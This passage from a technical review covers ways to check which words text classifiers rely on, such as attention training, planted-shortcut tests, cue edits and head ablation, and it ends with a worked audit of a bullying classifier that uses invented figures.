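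The removal tests are inconclusive. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after removing the highlighted words, was 0.417, below the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. But the trained head's precision of 0.937 and recall of 0.579 suggest that it highlights only three or four words in a typical post, and Mathew and colleagues removed five. Removing fewer words would normally cause a smaller drop. Sufficiency was better, at −0.013 against 0.057, so the highlighted words alone were enough for the prediction.

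Effects on fairness were mixed. On posts that mention a targeted community, the score for separating abusive from normal posts was 0.714, below ordinary BERT's 0.762, but the score for catching abuse of such communities was 0.835, above BERT's 0.757. Training attention on rationales may therefore have changed which posts the classifier gets wrong, though the comparison uses figures from another research group's models.

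### Training gradient-based scores instead

Gradient-based scores follow a word's influence to the output, so training them might change what a model relies on more than training attention does. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried this without human rationales. At each step, they computed gradient times input at RoBERTa's last layer, flagged the quarter of tokens with the largest scores, and penalised the squares of those scores:

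$$L_r=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}a_i^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is a token's gradient-based score and $M$ is the set of flagged tokens. The method treats high-scoring tokens as suspect, but in a sentiment classifier these may well include "terrible" and "great". In effect, it stops the model from relying too heavily on any small set of tokens.

They trained on three kinds of text and tested on a fourth. Moving from reviews to tweets was the hardest case. F1 fell by 0.244 when the penalty applied to tokens chosen by their scores, and by 0.261 when it applied to random tokens. The standard deviations over eight seeds were 0.015 and 0.020, so the difference is suggestive but could be chance. On the other three test domains, choosing tokens by their scores made little difference.

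The method also didn't clearly beat ordinary training. Its F1 on tweets was 0.706, while a plain BERT that Harkare and colleagues trained only on Amazon reviews scored 0.720. Their heatmaps show less weight on usernames and slang after training, but they use the same score at the same layer as the penalty. As with attention, confirming the change would require a different score.

The researchers had first hoped to predict the loss from how much Integrated Gradients scores differed between two kinds of text. Across 12 pairs of training and test domains, three versions of this measure had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the loss.

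Results look better in image classification. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained relevance maps to match outlines of the object in each picture. The maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's features by their gradients, although the paper calls them attention. If $\alpha$ is the average relevance inside the outline and $\beta$ the average outside it, the penalty is

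$$L_r=\beta-\alpha.$$

For a vision transformer trained on photographs of pets, the overlap between the map and the animal reached 80.2% with the outlines, compared with 3.2% when training used rough regions from CLIP, a general image-and-text model. Hundal and colleagues also report that predictions depended more on the highlighted regions and that performance on new images stayed the same or improved. Ferreira and colleagues cite *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) as evidence that such training can help image classifiers on unfamiliar data.

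Images may suit the method better because an outline contains the whole object, while a rationale often leaves out useful words. But Grad-CAM uses a single layer, so earlier layers could mix in information from the background, just as earlier layers of BERT can mix in information from punctuation.

### How far the change reaches

Penalizing last-layer attention reliably changes the attention map but has a much smaller effect on what the model relies on. There is some effect, since human rationales helped against the planted punctuation and random words mostly did not. To shift reliance substantially, Ferreira and colleagues had to constrain a score that covers the whole network, and the classifier became less accurate.

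Training attention to follow human rationales makes it harder for developers of bullying classifiers to notice shortcuts. Before the training, high attention on a full stop is at least a reason to check whether the classifier uses punctuation as a shortcut. Afterwards, the attention map will tend to highlight "idiot" whether or not the shortcut is still there, so developers have to look for shortcuts by changing the text and checking whether the prediction changes.

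## Tests with a known answer, and how to read a set of checks

When a classifier labels a real post, nobody knows which words it used. Theory doesn't settle which scoring method to trust either. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements at once. Researchers therefore build cases where they know the answer. They plant a shortcut in the training data, as in the film reviews with added "!" and "?", confirm that the classifier learned it, and check whether the word scores reveal it.

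### Planted shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another planted token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The harder versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", which BERT sentiment classifiers can learn to follow while largely ignoring the rest of the review.

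They copied some of the original texts, inserted the tokens at random places, and set each copy's label by the tokens alone. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. BERT classifiers trained on the mixture correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data correctly labeled 50%, so the tokens must have determined the first group's predictions.

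The table shows the share of planted tokens in BERT's input that each method ranked at the top. The first three columns of numbers are for toxicity, and the last covers all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Word score | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Range over nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.59–1.00 |
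| Integrated Gradients, blank-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.45 |

The simplest method, the gradient's length, did best on BERT but not on a recurrent network, where it usually found just one of the two tokens in the harder shortcuts and gradient times input often did better. The results come from a single training run per model. The planted tokens were also new to BERT's vocabulary, so their vectors had not been pretrained. This could affect gradient times input, which uses the token's vector directly.

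The cyberbullying studies judged attention by how well it agreed with Integrated Gradients. Bastings and colleagues, who didn't test attention, found that on toxicity comments with a single planted token, Integrated Gradients ranked that token first in only 16 to 69% of texts, depending on the baseline and on whether it was applied to the probability or the score before softmax. Some of the disagreement between attention and Integrated Gradients in the cyberbullying studies may therefore come from errors in Integrated Gradients.

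A planted shortcut gives a known answer only if the classifier can't do well without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that this condition failed in an earlier image benchmark. Its designers expected scores to highlight the background, but a model could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone. Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by corrupting the labels first. With two labels, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a marker that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the marker has an expected accuracy of at most

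$$\max(r,\,1-r).$$

If $r=0.8$, a classifier with 95% accuracy on a large test set must be using the marker. If $r=0.5$, nothing else in the text helps, and a classifier that ignored the marker would have about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 55% of 1,000 test posts right.

They also noticed that a classifier can use a marker's absence. If every bullying post has the marker and no harmless post does, a post without it must be harmless, but a word score can't highlight a token that isn't there. So in their image tests, they counted every region where a marker could have appeared. SHAP did best of five methods, but only 69% of its total score fell inside these regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The right answer was close to 100%.

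### A rarer shortcut and the heads that carry it

Real shortcuts are usually weaker than these. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names, which already appear in film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 short reviews and put a chosen actor's name into about 0.3% of them, always with the same label. Adding the name planted in negative reviews to positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. Adding the name planted in positive reviews to negative test reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review whose planted name pointed to the wrong label.

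To find out how the name affected the predicted label, they replaced it with a neutral name and copied the resulting activations, one component at a time, into the original run. A few late attention heads had the largest direct effect, especially one in layer 11. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the model towards the name's label. Switching off these heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors.

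Attention helped to find this shortcut, but Eshuijs and colleagues first selected heads by their effect on the label, then multiplied each attention weight by the amount of label information the head would take from that position. The resulting score separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME and better than Integrated Gradients. They warn that the score could still mislead when a full stop has collected information from the whole sentence.

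### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that appeared with one class in training.

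They first measured how much each model depended on the shortcut. They took images that the model had not put in the class associated with the shortcut, added the shortcut, and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

Gradient-based maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the model ignored it too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found that some methods tended to highlight features the model didn't use. Blurred backgrounds were harder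 than tags to detect with every method.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, both groups gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. Among people who had no warning, three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and also saw results from a method that tests how the output responds to a concept the user names. That method is little help to users who haven't thought of the relevant concept.

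*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of spurious and normal models, but a developer with a single classifier has no normal model to compare it with.

The same difficulty arises with text. A reader who suspects that the classifier uses punctuation will notice a highlighted full stop, but one who knows about attention sinks may dismiss it. If the classifier relies on a post's length, there may be no word to highlight.

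Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to find unsuspected cues automatically. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether a classifier uses them. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, this produced ten patterns, six of which contained words for groups such as religions. A simpler search for the single words most associated with a label found only insults. The method still misses cues that can't be written as a test on the text, such as topic or style.

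### Changing one cue

In a cue edit, one changes a single feature of a post without changing its correct label, then compares the predictions before and after the edit. Madsen and colleagues point out that word scores often don't measure the effect of an edit that is meaningful to people.

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o write such edits and a different language model check that the correct label had survived. A person audited 100 of the accepted edits and agreed in 94 cases. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 0.03 on average and the drop was statistically significant.

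On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT used nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result for three random seeds. The odds of a "contradiction" label were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model passed the test for using this pattern. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but it doesn't show that the model learned it.

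For toxicity, both models used all ten patterns, including frequent second-person pronouns and derogatory language. Derogatory language is an odd thing to call a shortcut, since it is much of what a toxicity classifier should detect. The edits show that a model depends on a feature, but a person has to decide whether it should. When patterns occurred together, the edits removed several at once, so the measured effect may overstate what each one contributes.

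A negative result can also be misread. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 sentiment words or similar cues in film-review classifiers and found that the models used none of them. But to remove "terrible" while keeping a review negative, the editor has to express the same opinion in other words. If the edit says "awful", the prediction should stay the same even if the classifier relied on "terrible" in the original. The result shows that the classifiers didn't need those particular words, but they may still have used them.

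Swapping identity words is a useful cue edit for abuse detectors. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, replaced words for one group with words for another and measured the change in the predicted probability. They then checked whether 16 kinds of word score, including attention, rollout and flow, were higher on identity words in the comments where the swap had a larger effect. For BERT, scores from removing the word and measuring the change tracked the swap's effect most closely, and the length of the gradient also did well. Removal has an advantage here because it resembles the swap. Wang and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of correlations from different groups of comments, so negative correlations could count in a score's favor. Even so, they found word scores unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models.

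A classifier can pass a test that edits one cue and still be unfair. Swapping words for Black and white people changed BERT's probabilities by about 3.2 percentage points on average. Training on swapped copies reduced this change to 0.5 points, but the gap between the two groups in the share of toxic comments BERT missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

Functional test suites collect many short cases and group them by the ability they require. HateCheck does this for hate speech, with groups such as negated hate and replies that quote hate to condemn it. A similar suite for bullying could include negated insults and reported ones, such as "he called me an idiot". A classifier that flags every post with "idiot" would do well on direct insults but fail both groups, so developers should report results for each group separately.

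HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, works the same way. Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT got only about 52% right on it, close to guessing, although it got roughly 84% on ordinary test pairs. RoBERTa got 74% on HANS. These figures don't measure how often such sentences occur in practice, because a suite's designers choose how many cases of each kind to include.

### Switching off heads and scrambling weights

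Head ablation tests attention heads instead of words, by switching off a head and measuring how much worse the classifier performs. In their review, Kadem and Zheng describe three ways to do this. The first is to set the head's output to zero. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 to each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. But a head may never normally output zero, so the second way, used by later researchers, is to replace its output with its average. The third, which Voita and colleagues used in 2019, is to add a learned switch to each head and a penalty on the number of heads kept, so the heads don't have to be tested individually.

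If the classifier performs worse with a head switched off, it was using that head. It may also have been using a head that makes no difference when switched off, because another head may do the same job.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) gives an example of attention heads that had little effect on an image model's error. The images were charts of sound with irrelevant titles and axis labels, and some early heads attended only to features such as text or edges. Removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, compared with 0.34% in layer 6. Even the larger increase is tiny, so the test gives little evidence about which heads could be removed together.

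Weight randomisation tests the explanation rather than the classifier. It replaces the learned weights with random numbers, computes the explanation again, and compares the result with the original explanation. If the two look the same, the explanation can't reflect anything the model learned. Zhou and colleagues trace this check to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and others. Another version compares the original explanation with one from a model trained on shuffled labels.

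For a BERT classifier, randomising all the weights is probably too easy a test, because untrained heads tend to spread their attention fairly evenly. Replacing the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones is more informative, and amounts to the before-and-after comparison that Kovaleva and colleagues made. An attention map that changes meets only a minimum requirement, since it could still highlight the wrong words.

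### What each check supports

A result from any of these checks needs a baseline, and a positive result supports only a limited claim.

| Check | What it measures | Baseline | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention against human rationales | Whether marked words rank high | Random scores; agreement between annotators | The map can guide a reader to those words | Whether the prediction depends on them |
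| Second word score | Estimated influence on the output | Random ranking; results on a planted shortcut | These words are worth testing | The effect of an actual edit |
| Planted shortcut | Whether a scoring method finds a known cue | Random ranking; a model trained without the cue | The method finds this kind of cue in this kind of model | Weaker cues and other kinds of cue |
| Weight randomisation | Whether the explanation changes with the weights | Differences between ordinary training runs | The explanation reflects something learned | Whether it is correct |
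| Removal of words | Change in output without the chosen words | Removing as many random words | The prediction depends on the chosen words | Repeated evidence; effects of broken text |
| Cue edit | Change in output when one feature changes | An equally small edit of another kind | The classifier depends on that feature | Features nobody edited |
| Functional test suite | Accuracy on cases that need one ability | Guessing; a simple keyword rule | The classifier can handle those cases | How common they are in real posts |
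| Head ablation | Loss from switching off a head | Switching off other heads | The classifier uses that head | Which words it carries; backup heads |
| Labelled posts from another platform | Performance on that platform | The same measure at home | The classifier works there | Why it works, and whether it works elsewhere |
| Several random seeds | Variation between training runs | Variation in home accuracy | The result doesn't depend on one lucky run | Other training data and pretrained models |

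### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT-base with five random seeds to detect bullying on a gaming forum. All the figures in this example are invented. The bullying posts and the harmless posts came from different export tools, and nobody has noticed that one tool added a full stop to the end of most of its posts. The home test set of 2,000 posts came from the same tools, and the classifiers' AUC on it is 0.93. The results below are averages over the five classifiers unless they are listed by seed.

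The developer takes 200 bullying posts that end in a full stop, asks annotators to mark the reasons for the label, and averages the last layer's [CLS] attention row over its heads.

| [CLS] | [SEP] | Punctuation | Marked words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

In the full attention map, the classifier appears to read mostly separators and punctuation. Without those tokens, the marked words get 40% of the remaining attention, although they are only 20% of the words. A developer who stopped here could report that the classifier is broken or that it is sensible, depending on which tokens the report included. The map justifies neither conclusion, so the developer keeps both versions and moves on.

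As a second word score, the developer chooses the length of the gradient because it reliably found planted tokens in BERT. Excluding [CLS] and [SEP], the top-scoring token is a marked word in 62% of the posts and the final full stop in 21%. Posts average 15 tokens, so a token picked at random would be the final full stop in about 7% of them. The developer now has reason to suspect that the classifier uses the full stop. They might not have suspected this with gradient times input, which often missed planted tokens in BERT.

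Removing the three top-scoring tokens lowers the average probability of bullying from 0.85 to 0.41, while removing three random tokens lowers it to 0.77. The first drop is much larger than damage to the sentence would explain, so the predictions depend on the top-scoring tokens. Most of those tokens are insults, but this isn't enough to approve the classifier. Every post in the test was bullying, so the test couldn't show how a full stop affects the prediction for a harmless post.

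In a cue edit, the developer takes 500 harmless posts without a final full stop, 20 of which the classifier wrongly flags. When the developer adds a full stop to each post, the classifier flags 75. Adding a comma in the middle instead gives 22. A full stop doesn't turn a harmless post into bullying, so the classifier has learned a shortcut.

The classifier has learned to use insults as well as punctuation. When the developer replaces the insult in each of the 200 bullying posts with a harmless word, as in "you expert .", the share flagged falls from 80% to 22%. It is too early to say that the classifier will fail on another platform, because that depends on how people there use full stops.

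The developer labels 1,000 posts from a second platform, a chat app, using the same instructions and finds 100 cases of bullying. Full stops are equally common in bullying posts and other posts there. AUC is 0.84, compared with 0.93 on the original platform. To see how much of the gap comes from the full stops, the developer removes every final full stop from both test sets and runs the classifiers again.

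| | Forum | Chat app | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Final full stops removed | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

More than half of the gap disappears, mostly because the forum score, which the shortcut had inflated, falls. With only 100 bullying posts in the chat sample, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. It could also come from unfamiliar insults. If the developer had measured only the drop from 0.93 to 0.84, they might have blamed new vocabulary and planned to collect more slang, which would not have fixed the classifier's reliance on full stops.

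**The seeds.** Finally, the developer looks at the five classifiers separately.

| Seed | Home AUC | Attention on punctuation | Harmless posts flagged after adding a full stop | Chat app AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 6% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 9% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 15% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 21% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 24% | 0.81 |

Each classifier flagged 4% of the harmless posts before the edit. A developer who had trained only the first one would have seen the rate rise from 4% to 6% and probably dismissed the shortcut. The first classifier also puts the most attention on punctuation, so choosing the classifier with the most sensible-looking attention map would have ruled out the best of the five.

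A better repair than deploying the first classifier is to remove final full stops from the training posts, and from any post before classifying it, and then retrain with several seeds. The first classifier would be simple to deploy, but its lead on the chat app may be partly luck, and it still relies partly on the shortcut. Repeating the full-stop edit on the new classifiers would be uninformative because an added full stop can't affect them. The developer should instead look for other traces of the export tools, such as differences in spacing or line breaks, and test the new classifiers on chat posts not used in the audit.
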